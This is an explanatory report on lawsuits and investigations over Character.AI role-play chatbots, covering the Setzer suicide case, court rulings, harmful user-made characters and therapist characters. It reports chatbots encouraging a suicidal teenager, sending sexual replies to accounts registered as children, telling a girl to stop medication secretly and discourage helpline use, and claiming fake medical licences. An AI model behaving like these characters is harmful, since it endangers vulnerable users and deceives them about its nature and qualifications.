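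On 23 February 2024, after Sewell Setzer III got in trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and promised Dany, a Character.AI chatbot, that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it urged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

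In that exchange, "come home" could be read as part of the romance or as a reference to suicide. A loving reply suited the romance but also encouraged a boy to die. The model's role-play training favoured the romantic reading. Sewell's earlier messages about suicide supported the other, but if they had dropped out of the context window by then, the model could not have connected them with his last words. A separate program that tracked suicidal messages could have made the connection.

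Sewell's attachment to Dany also gave him a reason to stay alive. In an exchange that the judge later quoted, he told her that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The chatbot responded by asking for further commitment, telling him to stay faithful and not to encourage romantic interest from other women.

Garcia acknowledged that the chat logs are incomplete evidence. Users can edit a character's reply, and some of the surviving messages are labeled "edited". She could not tell whether the original replies were milder or worse, and argued that the company should have the originals.

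Her case for causation rests largely on timing, since Sewell's decline began soon after he downloaded the app. His journal is direct evidence of how much Dany mattered to him. But he might already have been becoming depressed and turned to the characters for comfort. The surveys of adult users are limited by the same uncertainty about which came first. At trial, the court would have had to weigh his medical history and full chat logs.

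Character.AI responded publicly that it cared "deeply about the safety of our users" and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. In court, the company first argued that Garcia had no valid claim even if her account was accurate.

### Why Garcia sued over the product

Garcia's central claims came from product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. She alleged defective design, meaning that the product was unreasonably dangerous and the manufacturer could have made it safer, and failure to warn, meaning that the manufacturer knew of a danger and did not tell its customers. She brought both claims under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and under negligence, which does. For each claim, she had to show that the design or the lack of warning caused her son's death.

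The design faults that she alleged were mostly choices that applied to every character:

- The company let children in without a real age check.
- Characters insisted that they were human, wrote "uhm" and "heh", and displayed the moving dots that suggest a person typing.
- The company trained its model on data that contained sexual and otherwise harmful material.
- Parents had no controls, and the small notice that everything characters say is made up was easy to miss.

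Garcia proposed restricting the app to adults, charging for it as a way to check age, adding prominent warnings and removing the humanlike features. In later testimony to the US Senate, she also criticised the chatbots' memory, which she said captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

These faults do not depend on who wrote Dany. The complaint's account of Sewell's chats does not identify the character's author, and Garcia argues that the company controls all characters, including those that users create. Creators fill in a few text fields and never see the conversations that follow. In a chat, the creator's only text is the character's greeting, and the model writes the character's later messages. Character.AI displays the creator's name beside the greeting because the company's system did not generate it.

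To support this, her side created three characters and gave them instructions that the model might break. The first, Beth Dutton from the television series *Yellowstone*, "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone", but she kissed the tester within a few exchanges. The second, Maggie Lawson, was supposed to hate telling stories and refuse to tell one, but she told a story about Montana as soon as the tester asked. The third, Clean Talker, was supposed to never swear, but it immediately supplied a list of swear words when asked. In a new chat, it hesitated, then gave some.

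Short tests of three characters can show that a model sometimes ignores a creator's instructions, but not how often. Meta's much larger tests of its own models also found broken character instructions, but only in a minority of replies, so the failures that Garcia describes are real but not typical. Garcia is right that the creator lacked control over the conversation, but wrong that the creator's text made no difference. Clean Talker's hesitation in the second chat suggests that its instructions had some effect, and Garcia accepts in the complaint that a recognisable name can shape a character's replies. Without the name Daenerys Targaryen, the model would have been much less likely to play a queen waiting for her lover.

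Another test is better evidence about the platform's filters. A tester registered as a 13-year-old and talked to characters that Character.AI's app recommended. One of them, called "CEO", wrote 4,135 words of a sexual scene in reply to 80 words from the tester. The platform's filter flagged the character's output eight times, but each time the system displayed a notice and then let the scene continue.

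Suing the company also made more legal and practical sense than suing a persona's creator, who is often an anonymous hobbyist with little money and no power to add an age check. US law generally protects platforms from liability for content their users post, so Garcia described the replies as Character.AI's own content. Courts have also usually refused to treat ideas in a book or game as defective products. That rule would have been an obstacle to a case built on Dany's personality, but a case about age checks might avoid it.

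### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

In early 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) therefore contains no findings about what happened to Sewell or why he died.

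The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' replies were speech that users had a right to receive. Conway addressed this argument in two steps.

Conway first accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights. People can usually assert only their own rights in court, but courts make an exception for sellers. In a 1976 case, a beer seller could challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, although the law discriminated against customers and not the seller. Conway reasoned that a company defending its users' access to chatbots was in a similar position.

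The second question was whether the replies counted as speech. The defendants compared the characters with the computer-controlled figures in video games and with people on social media, both of which courts had protected. Conway said the resemblance was not enough, because courts protect games for communicating ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants had to explain how a chatbot's output did the same. In her view, they failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

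Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett contrasted two ways of removing posts. In the first, a platform's owners decide to exclude a certain view and write an algorithm to carry out their decision, so the algorithm expresses their choice. In the second, the owners have an AI tool remove "hateful" content and leave it to a language model to decide what is hateful. Barrett asked whether, in the second case, a human had chosen to exclude a particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case and concluded that she was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage". She did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech.

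This reasoning is harder to apply to a user-created character than to a general chatbot. A person wrote Ms Harrow's greeting, so it is speech on any ordinary definition. Nobody chose the words of her reply "A bus is not an excuse", though the creator had decided that she would be strict and the company had trained the model to stay in role. It is unclear how much human choice must lie behind a reply for it to count as speech. Conway considered users' right to receive the replies but did not discuss the creators' expression.

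Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-expression group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory" and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues that Conway got the question wrong.

Conway's order contains some tension. To explain why users could have rights of their own, she quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment protects "speech," not speakers. If readers have a right to a text, it is not obvious why they should lose it because no person wrote the text. Garcia, however, argued that the company wanted to extend the protection given to "expressions of human volition" to a system that predicts words without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot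 Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The strongest version of her argument concerns the company's responsibility, since it could claim an author's protection while denying that it had meant anything its characters wrote.

Character.AI sought permission to appeal before the case ended. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported the request, as did FIRE. Conway refused, according to BASIS Independent's *Week 2.5*, a blog post on the website of a group of private schools. One condition for such an appeal is that it could help end the litigation sooner. Garcia was also challenging the app's design features, so a ruling that the replies were speech might not have ended her case. The parties settled before any higher court examined the question.

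### Defects in the app and ideas in the conversation

The defendants also argued that strict product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Florida's courts had no settled definition of a product that covered software, and they started from physical examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

In earlier cases, courts had dismissed product liability claims over violence that players had allegedly copied from video games or learned from *Dungeons & Dragons*, because the alleged danger lay in the games' ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, so the alleged fault did not involve any idea the app expressed.

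The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same distinction to Garcia's allegations. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, and not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She gave examples of both kinds:

| Alleged defects in the app | Complaints about content |
|---|---|
| No confirmation of users' ages | The sexual nature of some conversations |
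| No way to report harmful conversations | Characters' remarks about suicide |
| Characters programmed with human mannerisms | |
| No option to exclude indecent content | |

The app's design could support a product claim. Conway reasoned that what the characters wrote may have harmed Sewell, but that those conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Age checks fit the distinction well. A company can add one without changing what any character says, and a check that worked would have kept a 14-year-old out. Human mannerisms are harder to classify. A typing indicator is part of the interface, but "uhm" is text that the model generates as part of the character's speech, and a novelist might write the same thing. Fine-tuning for engagement is hard to classify for the same reason, because it is a design decision that takes effect only through the wording of replies.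 Conway did not have to settle these questions to let the suit continue.

Her causal test could also be too broad. Almost any harmful conversation in an app is "only possible" because some feature allowed it, so a plaintiff could turn most complaints about content into complaints about design. But at trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that a particular safer design would probably have prevented her son's death. That would have been easier to argue for an effective age limit than for the removal of typing dots.

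The persona falls mostly in the right-hand column because Dany's devotion and jealousy are ideas in a story, whether a creator wrote them into the definition or the model generated them from the name. Conway's distinction therefore favors plaintiffs who say little about the character. This is one reason the lawsuits contain less evidence about persona text than their focus on named characters would suggest.

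Conway also found that Garcia had stated a valid negligence claim. Garcia argued that Character.AI owed Sewell a special duty because it controlled the chatbots, but Conway found no legal authority for this, since such duties usually depend on physical custody, as in a hospital. She relied instead on a broader rule that a company must take reasonable steps to reduce a foreseeable risk it creates and can control. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks and released the app anyway. Because the rule depends on control, it is less likely to apply to the character's creator, who cannot read the chats or stop them.

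The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim, arguing that Garcia had not shown that she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. Conway ruled that the complaint only had to allege that Garcia would have kept him off the app had she known of its dangers. She also let Garcia proceed with claims of unfair trade practices, unjust enrichment and breach of a Florida law against online sexual conduct with minors.

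Conway permanently dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The conduct was not outrageous in the narrow sense that Florida law requires, which typically involves offensive physical contact. It was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present to witness it.

### The claims against Google

Garcia sued Google because of Character.AI's origins, though Google did not run the company and a spokesman has said that Google played no role in developing its products. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to found Character.AI. Google sold the company cloud computing from May 2023. In August 2024, months after Sewell's death, Google licensed Character.AI's model and rehired both founders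 in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

Garcia had two theories of Google's liability. Under the first, Google was like the supplier of a part in a defective machine. A supplier can be liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into a product and this made the product defective. Conway noted that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's data centres. Conway found these allegations, taken as true, sufficient.

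The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. As evidence of knowledge, Conway pointed to research by Google's own employees on the dangers of its language models, including a warning that people might read too much meaning into the text. The help she cited was computing services that Google had adapted to Character.AI's needs. She distinguished the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the Islamic State, because those companies had given the group only what everyone else received.

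The inference about knowledge is the weaker of the two, because a general warning about conversational models is not the same as knowledge that another company's app is dangerous to a particular group of children. Conway said only that the allegations could support the inference, and Google could have contested it with evidence.

These claims concerned the base model and the computing behind it rather than any character. They raised the possibility that a company could be liable for a model even though another company had turned it into a role-play service and a user had written the persona. Conway's distinction between published technology and active involvement would have limited that liability, but she did not consider a developer such as EleutherAI, which released GPT-J for anyone to use.

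The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Shazeer also argued that he was not personally liable for harm from the company's services. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on jurisdiction and allowed the founders to raise the objection again later.

### The Texas, Colorado and New York cases

Two Texas families filed a joint suit in December 2024. One family alleged that their 17-year-old son, who has autism and had started using Character.AI at 15, became isolated, lost weight and began to harm himself after a character called Shonie described doing so. Another character responded to his complaints about limits on screen time by sympathising with children who kill their parents. The second family said that their daughter had downloaded the app at nine and encountered sexual conversations for almost two years. The families blamed the lack of effective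 age checks and a design that kept children engaged and turned them against their parents. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but said that it was developing a separate model for teenagers. It also asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, and the request was still undecided when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a commentary on the Garcia ruling.

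Three more suits followed in September 2025. The most serious concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. She had confided in a character called Hero, named after a boy in the video game *Omori*. Her family alleged that she told Hero of her suicidal feelings, and that it answered with sympathy and encouraged her to keep talking but never directed her to help. They blamed the product's design, which they said deepened her dependence and had no means of stopping the conversation, alerting her parents or contacting anyone who could intervene. The complaint also described sexual conversations with other characters.

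In the game, Hero is kind and dependable, and a faithful imitation of him would comfort a friend in distress. That role is not obviously dangerous, but a comforting character can be a poor substitute for help when a child is suicidal. As in the Belgian case, screening characters for cruelty would probably have missed the danger.

A second Colorado family alleged that characters had engaged their daughter in sexually explicit conversations despite the parents' efforts to control her devices. They also accused Google of giving parents false confidence in Family Link, its parental-control service. In the New York case, a girl identified as Nina role-played with characters from children's books, including the *Harry Potter* series. Her family alleged that the conversations became sexual and manipulative, and that one character said her mother was mistreating her. She attempted suicide after her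 mother cut off her access to the app. The alleged faults were again a lack of safeguards for children and a design that fostered dependence.

Character.AI responded to the September suits by expressing sympathy for the families and saying it had invested heavily in safety. Google said it was a separate company with no part in designing or managing the app. The creators of the characters were not defendants in any of the cases.

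The families in these suits describe similar failures involving very different characters, including a jealous queen, a dependable friend and figures from children's fiction. They say that children gained access to the platform, conversations became romantic or sexual, and children who expressed distress did not get help. A fault in the shared model or product would explain these similarities. But the Social Media Victims Law Center represented families in all of these cases and had good legal reasons to emphasise design faults, so some of the similarity comes from how lawyers selected and framed the cases. The suits also leave out children who used the same characters without serious harm.

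### The settlement of January 2026

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026, as The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports. The same round of settlements covered the Texas case, both Colorado cases and the New York case, and the parties did not disclose the terms. A settlement does not establish wrongdoing, because companies settle strong and weak claims alike to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

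The agreement ended the best opportunity so far to examine how the characters worked. A trial could have revealed Dany's definition, the company's instructions to the model, the original versions of Sewell's edited chats and any internal records of suicidal messages. Experts could then have rerun the conversations with a different persona, or with none, and compared the model's replies. Outsiders can see what some characters wrote but can only infer whether the character's definition, the company's instructions or the model itself was responsible.

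No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused any of the deaths and injuries. Conway's ruling lets later plaintiffs argue that a chatbot app is a product, but it does not bind other courts, and her view of speech was explicitly provisional. She did not decide whether a character's creator could share liability, because nobody had sued one.

Other litigation has continued, including a suit that Kentucky's attorney general filed in the month of the settlements. The company's finances are now a further obstacle for families. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In the United States, bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company and makes people who have claims against it compete with its other creditors for payment. It does not automatically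 pause claims against anyone else, so Google's disputed role could matter more in any future case.

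## Characters whose theme is itself harmful

Most of the characters in the families' lawsuits came from ordinary fiction, and a moderator would have had little reason to block one called Hero. The creator's own text contributes most clearly to the harm when the character's theme is itself harmful. Creators have published child characters for sexual role-play, anorexia coaches, school shooters, and imitations of teenagers who have died. Character.AI's terms forbid all of these, but researchers and reporters kept finding them with simple searches.

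### Graphika's search of five platforms

Graphika's *Character Flaws*, from March 2025, is the broadest search for such characters. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, chose five platforms for their high monthly traffic: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Its analysts searched each platform for terms linked to three themes and looked for characters active on 31 January 2025.

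| Theme | Characters found |
|---|---|
| Sexualised minors on Chub AI | 7,140 labelled as sexualised girls, and about 4,000 labelled as underage characters for abuse scenarios |
| Sexualised minors on the other four platforms | More than 100 |
| Eating disorders and self-harm | No total given |
| Hate and violent extremism, including mass killers | No more than 50 on any platform |

Graphika counted over 10,000 characters presented as sexualised minors, almost all of them on Chub AI. Creators there label such characters openly, which makes them easier to count. The two Chub AI figures may overlap. The analysts relied on the creators' text, the pictures and users' comments and did not talk to any of the characters, so the figures show what creators advertised, not how the models replied.

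Graphika's examples from Chub AI had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, while a single scenario on JanitorAI had 4.5 million.

Chub AI mainly hosts "character cards", files that describe a character's personality and background. Users can download many of these cards and run them elsewhere with a model of their choice, and some cards recommended particular commercial models. Deleting a card from the site would not remove the copies users had already downloaded.

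Graphika's analysts talked to characters about eating disorders. "Buddies" claimed to share the user's disorder and praised the user for not eating, while "coaches" used insults to enforce a diet. Graphika says online communities "trained" these characters, but on Character.AI their members only wrote text for them. The slang the characters used could have come from that text or from the model's training data. The analysts also easily got similar abuse from general-purpose chatbots, so it doesn't require a character platform. But with a published character, users don't have to write instructions, and other people can come across it.

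The extremist characters were few but varied. Six imitated Adolf Hitler and repeated his ideology. Nearly a dozen imitated Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Another dozen were racist or antisemitic caricatures, apparently made for users to abuse. Most of the mass-shooter characters were made for erotic role-play, with the killings as backstory. Graphika argues that such characters can influence how people see real violence, but it did not measure any effect on users.

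Keyword searches miss characters whose creators avoid the expected words, and can pick up harmless characters that use them. Platforms may also block searches for terms such as "eating disorder", so a short list of results does not mean that few such characters exist. Graphika compares its count of extremist characters only with "tens or hundreds of thousands" of characters per platform, which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

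### The people who make them

To learn who wrote the characters, Graphika collected the 20,000 most active posts from each of eight Reddit forums over six months. It also read public Discord servers and archives of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and mapped accounts on X that discuss eating disorders and self-harm.

Communities devoted to eating disorders, self-harm and famous killers existed long before language models. Their members adopted chatbots to pursue the same interests, and some said they had joined these communities to feel less alone. The makers of extreme sexual characters formed a community around the technology itself. They held weekly competitions, took commissions and polled each other for ideas, and skilled members shared material that beginners could reuse. Characters that simply repeated extremist ideas seemed to be the work of individuals.

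These creators disagreed about what was acceptable. Those on Reddit broadly agreed that under-18s should stay off platforms with explicit content, and some thought that sexualised underage characters went too far. Contributors to 4chan showed little concern. Some creators labelled disturbing characters with a warning tag borrowed from fan fiction. The tag helps users avoid such material and could also help moderators find it.

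Stricter rules on one platform can move these users to another. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as popular platforms tightened their restrictions, banned users looked for services with fewer. It also found that dozens of do-it-yourself chatbot platforms had appeared.

### What happened after reporters complained

Graphika's analysts had avoided talking to the predatory characters, but Futurism's reporters did so for *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024), posing as teenagers of 15 and 16. One character, Anderley, had a public profile that listed "pedophilic and abusive tendencies". It flattered the supposed 15-year-old, urged her to keep the contact secret and made the conversation sexual. Another, Pastor, whose profile mentioned an "affinity for younger girls", started a sexual scene without prompting. Both characters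 behaved as their profiles described, but nobody tested the same model without the profiles.

Character.AI replied that it had removed the characters and that their creator had "grossly violated" its policies. It admitted that its checks should have caught some of the terms, and said it had changed the product as a result. But one character stayed online until the reporters asked about it again, and a search still turned up others with similar profiles.

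Futurism found the same pattern with eating disorders. A coach character with more than 13,900 chats encouraged a user who claimed to be a 16-year-old of healthy weight to become dangerously thin. A "comfort" character for people with eating disorders told the user not to call a helpline. Character.AI removed only some of the characters the reporters had identified. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention, said that researchers had not yet studied the effects of such chatbots well, but that similar material in older formats increases the risk of eating disorders.

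In December 2024, Futurism reported on dozens of Character.AI characters based on school shooters and their victims. Character.AI deleted the ones it had been shown. Later, Character.AI's own system emailed a Futurism test account registered to a 14-year-old, inviting the user back to a character named after a school in Belgrade where a pupil had killed ten people. A member of the public had written the character, and its text gave the user's classmates the first names of murdered girls. Character.AI then switched the character off but left its creator's other characters about the shooting online.

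By March 2026, Futurism could again find characters based on killers under their full names, including 24 on a single account. That is almost half of Graphika's highest count for an entire platform. The two searches were more than a year apart, but the comparison suggests that Graphika's count was low. When CNN investigated violent content on chatbots that month, Character.AI pointed to its "prominent disclaimers" and said that conversations with its characters were fictional, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Disclaimers do little about characters that glorify real killers, though they can help users who might mistake a character for a person.

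Characters based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein also kept turning up. Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators* reports that Character.AI took some down after a press inquiry in 2024. A year later, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* described "Bestie Epstein", which had nearly 3,000 chats according to NewsX. Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* found more after the company had restricted chat to adults, and reported that minors could still read the descriptions. It is unclear whether these were new copies or old characters the company had missed.

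### Imitations of dead children

Drew Crecente's daughter, Jennifer Ann, was in high school when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In 2024, Crecente learned from a Google alert that Character.AI had a character based on her. Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006* (2024) reports that the character used her name and yearbook photograph, and that people had chatted with it at least 69 times. Crecente used the company's support form to ask it to remove the character and prevent others like it, and received an automatic reply. His brother, a well-known games journalist, complained on X. Character.AI answered him within about an hour and a half, saying it had removed the character for breaking its rules on impersonation.

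The creator's description of Jennifer Ann mentioned no violence. It called her a "knowledgable and friendly AI character" with expertise in video-game news, apparently because the creator had confused her with her uncle. The character harmed her family, who had not consented to it and had to face her death again. A safety check that screened only for dangerous words or replies would have passed this character.

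Later that year, The Telegraph found chatbots imitating two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered. One used Molly's photograph with a slight misspelling of her name and claimed to be an expert on her final years, according to Newsio (2024). BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reports that the foundation set up in Molly's memory called the characters "sickening". Character.AI said it had deleted them and that it moderated characters proactively and in response to reports. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Megan Garcia had found chatbots imitating her son, Sewell Setzer. The company removed those too and said it kept adding to its blocklist of characters.

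Character.AI's terms banned impersonating "any person or entity", but the site was full of chatbots of living celebrities, so the company cannot have enforced that rule literally. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that the chatbot imitating Jennifer Ann was "not quite impersonation", since it was openly an AI, but was not parody either. Some people create chatbots of dead relatives to help them grieve. Consent distinguishes these cases better than the character's text does, but a platform cannot tell from a name and a photograph whether a family agreed.

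### Fifty characters and five invented children

Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested what children might encounter on Character.AI. For ParentsTogether Action's September 2025 report, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They picked ten characters to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and stated the child's age early in each conversation. They talked to each character for 15 minutes, then continued for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that offered ideas and showed curiosity about the user.

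In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Replies | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Simulated sexual acts, but also flirting, excessive praise and cuddling |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Threats with weapons, offers of drugs |
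| Mental health risks | 58 | Advice to stop taking medication, insults |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Slurs, but also failing to challenge a stereotype |

This rate does not measure how often an ordinary child would encounter harm. The categories are broad, and one long romantic scene could add many replies to the total. Dropping the less responsive characters after 15 minutes probably also raised the rate. The groups were campaigning to restrict the site to adults. They do not report how often two researchers independently gave a reply the same label.

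Testers prompted some of the harmful replies more than others. A homework helper refused to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old and discussed cannabis sweets only after the tester asked for another "party favor" and suggested "gummies". In another conversation, the tester proposed humiliating a transgender classmate and the character helped plan it. Other characters went further on their own. When a 13-year-old mentioned her antidepressants, Rey from *Star Wars* suggested she stop taking them and helped her hide this from her parents. Eeyore told the same girl that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. A 34-year-old art teacher took a 12-year-old to his private office and hinted at romantic feelings for someone at the school. The tester guessed that he meant her and said she felt the same.

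Few of these characters had an obviously harmful theme. Eeyore is gloomy in the books, but he does not turn children against their friends. The Doctor from *Doctor Who* told a 14-year-old that he used to hit them when the two were a couple, which has no basis in the series. The researchers did not publish the characters' definitions, so some of this behavior could have come from hidden text written by the creators. For the familiar characters, the model more likely improvised, and its tendency toward romance and agreement shaped what it produced.

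Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, said that the groups had not consulted the company before publication, so he could not comment on how they designed the test. He said the company would adjust its controls if appropriate. According to CCStartup, a spokesperson called "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because the exchanges were not between two humans. The objection is fair if the word implies that someone intended to abuse a child, but it does not address the finding that accounts registered to children received sexual replies.

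Real children have received such replies too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a girl about to start sixth grade whose mother found her chats with a character called "Mafia Husband". The character made sexual remarks, and when the girl objected, it told her she had no choice. Her mother was convinced an adult predator was writing the messages. The character's name hinted at its theme, but mafia romance is a popular genre on the site.

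### Why names and keywords are a poor guide

Character.AI has repeatedly said that it uses "industry-standard" and custom blocklists. A blocklist checks a character's text against a list of forbidden words and names and blocks any match. Anderley's profile and the killers' full names should have been easy to catch, but the lists were either incomplete or poorly enforced.

Other characters are harder to catch. A creator can change the spelling of a name and use a photograph to identify the person, as happened with Molly Russell. Communities also have their own slang, which changes and often consists of otherwise harmless words. Each new spelling or term gets through until someone reports it and the company blocks it.

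Adding ordinary words to the keyword list would flag far too many characters. Kieserman and colleagues found a school setting in 14% of randomly sampled characters, and Character.AI has said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. If the number were 200,000, adding "school" would give moderators about 28,000 extra characters to review every day, nearly all of them unrelated to shootings or abuse. The same words can also appear in characters with opposite purposes. A character that supports recovery from an eating disorder and one that encourages starvation may both mention the disorder. A harmful character can also have a reassuring description, as the "comfort" character that opposed helplines did.

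Characters also seem to have received little review before publication. When ParentsTogether's researchers published their own character, it went live immediately with no sign of a safety review. An automatic check could have run without the researchers seeing it, but a check at that stage would probably have missed Eeyore's remark about the birthday party.

After someone finds a harmful character, checking its creator's account is often a better way to find others than searching for the character's name. Checking the account would have exposed the other characters about the Belgrade shooting, and finding any one of the 24 characters portraying killers would have led to the other 23.

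## Characters that posed as therapists and doctors

"Psychiatrist" would be as poor a blocklist term as "school" because it appears in hospital dramas, horror stories and jokes, and a character with that job breaks no obvious rule. But some of these characters claim to hold a real licence when users ask about their qualifications. Psychologists, consumer groups and state officials have complained about such claims since late 2024, and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over one of them in May 2026.

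### How a job title turns into a licence

Pennsylvania's suit concerns a character named Emilie, whose public description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked Emilie from the many characters that came up. He told her he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. She brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could do one to see whether medication might help, she replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

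Emilie also said that she had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was on the British medical register. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie said she had a licence there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave an invalid licence number.

Emilie's public description contains none of these details. The state quotes only that text, so the creator may have written more in a definition, but few creators would think to prepare a Pennsylvania licence number. The model most likely invented it. Writing about psychiatrists often mentions medical schools, registrations and years of practice, and a model playing one can draw on those details. A practising psychiatrist who is asked whether she has a licence will probably say yes. After the words "my license number is", nearly every likely continuation is a string of digits, which the model can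 produce without consulting any register. To answer truthfully that Emilie is software and has no licence, the model would have to drop the role that fine-tuning trained it to keep.

The investigator's question also shaped the answer. Emilie described a British career until he mentioned Pennsylvania, then claimed a past in Philadelphia. A check before publication would have trouble catching the false number, because the character produces it only when a user asks. Chai's method of replaying old conversations through a new character could catch it only if one of those conversations included a question about credentials.

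Some creators write the false credential themselves. One popular Character.AI character introduces itself as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), a claim that a simple text check could find. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, built a chatbot on Meta's platform that was designed not to act as a licensed therapist, but it did so anyway, according to Dexerto's *Meta's AI chatbots reported to US government*. This was a single test by a group campaigning against the company. However, the result fits Meta's own measurements of its models breaking character instructions, and it suggests that deleting the word "licensed" from creators' text would not keep it out of the conversations.

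### How many people used them

Emilie was a minor character, with about 45,500 interactions by 17 April 2026, according to the state. "Psychologist" had more than 4,000 times as many in Lee and Joseph's crawl. TechSpot and Xataka On's *More and More People Use AI Chatbots for Therapy* give the figures that consumer groups cited in 2025.

| Character | Platform | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | Character.AI | 197 million interactions by January 2025 |
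| Therapist: "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" | Character.AI | 46 million messages by June 2025 |
| Trauma therapist: "licensed trauma therapist" | Character.AI | 800,000 interactions by June 2025 |
| Emilie | Character.AI | About 45,500 interactions by April 2026 |
| Therapy: "your trusted ear, always here" | Meta AI Studio | 2 million interactions by June 2025 |

The message counts show that demand was large and that the most popular characters had plain names, which anyone searching for help would find. They don't measure how many people used the characters as therapists, because one long conversation can add hundreds of messages to a total, and some users were surely writing stories set in a therapist's office.

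Character.AI describes its characters as user-created, and Futurism pointed out that this gives no assurance that anyone with psychological expertise helped make them. Such expertise would have been of limited help, because even a qualified psychologist who wrote a careful character definition would not have controlled the replies.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The American Psychological Association, the largest association of psychologists in the United States, was early to complain. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, in December 2024 (Harris, 2025). According to Futurism, he argued that chatbots posing as qualified human professionals fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC". Character.AI responded by pointing to a disclaimer on its site.

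Evans repeated the warning to a Commission panel in February 2025. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that he cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. One was Sewell Setzer, who had used a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. His case is weak evidence about therapist characters because, according to his mother, the character that mattered most to him was Daenerys.

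Evans also objected that the characters went along with mistaken or dangerous beliefs that a clinician would often question. He called their algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI 'therapists'*. The criticism would also apply to a character that admitted it had no licence, but a false licence makes matters worse by giving the user a reason to trust the advice. The problem extends beyond characters. PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reports a Brown University finding that chatbots giving mental-health support created a false sense of empathy and reinforced false beliefs.

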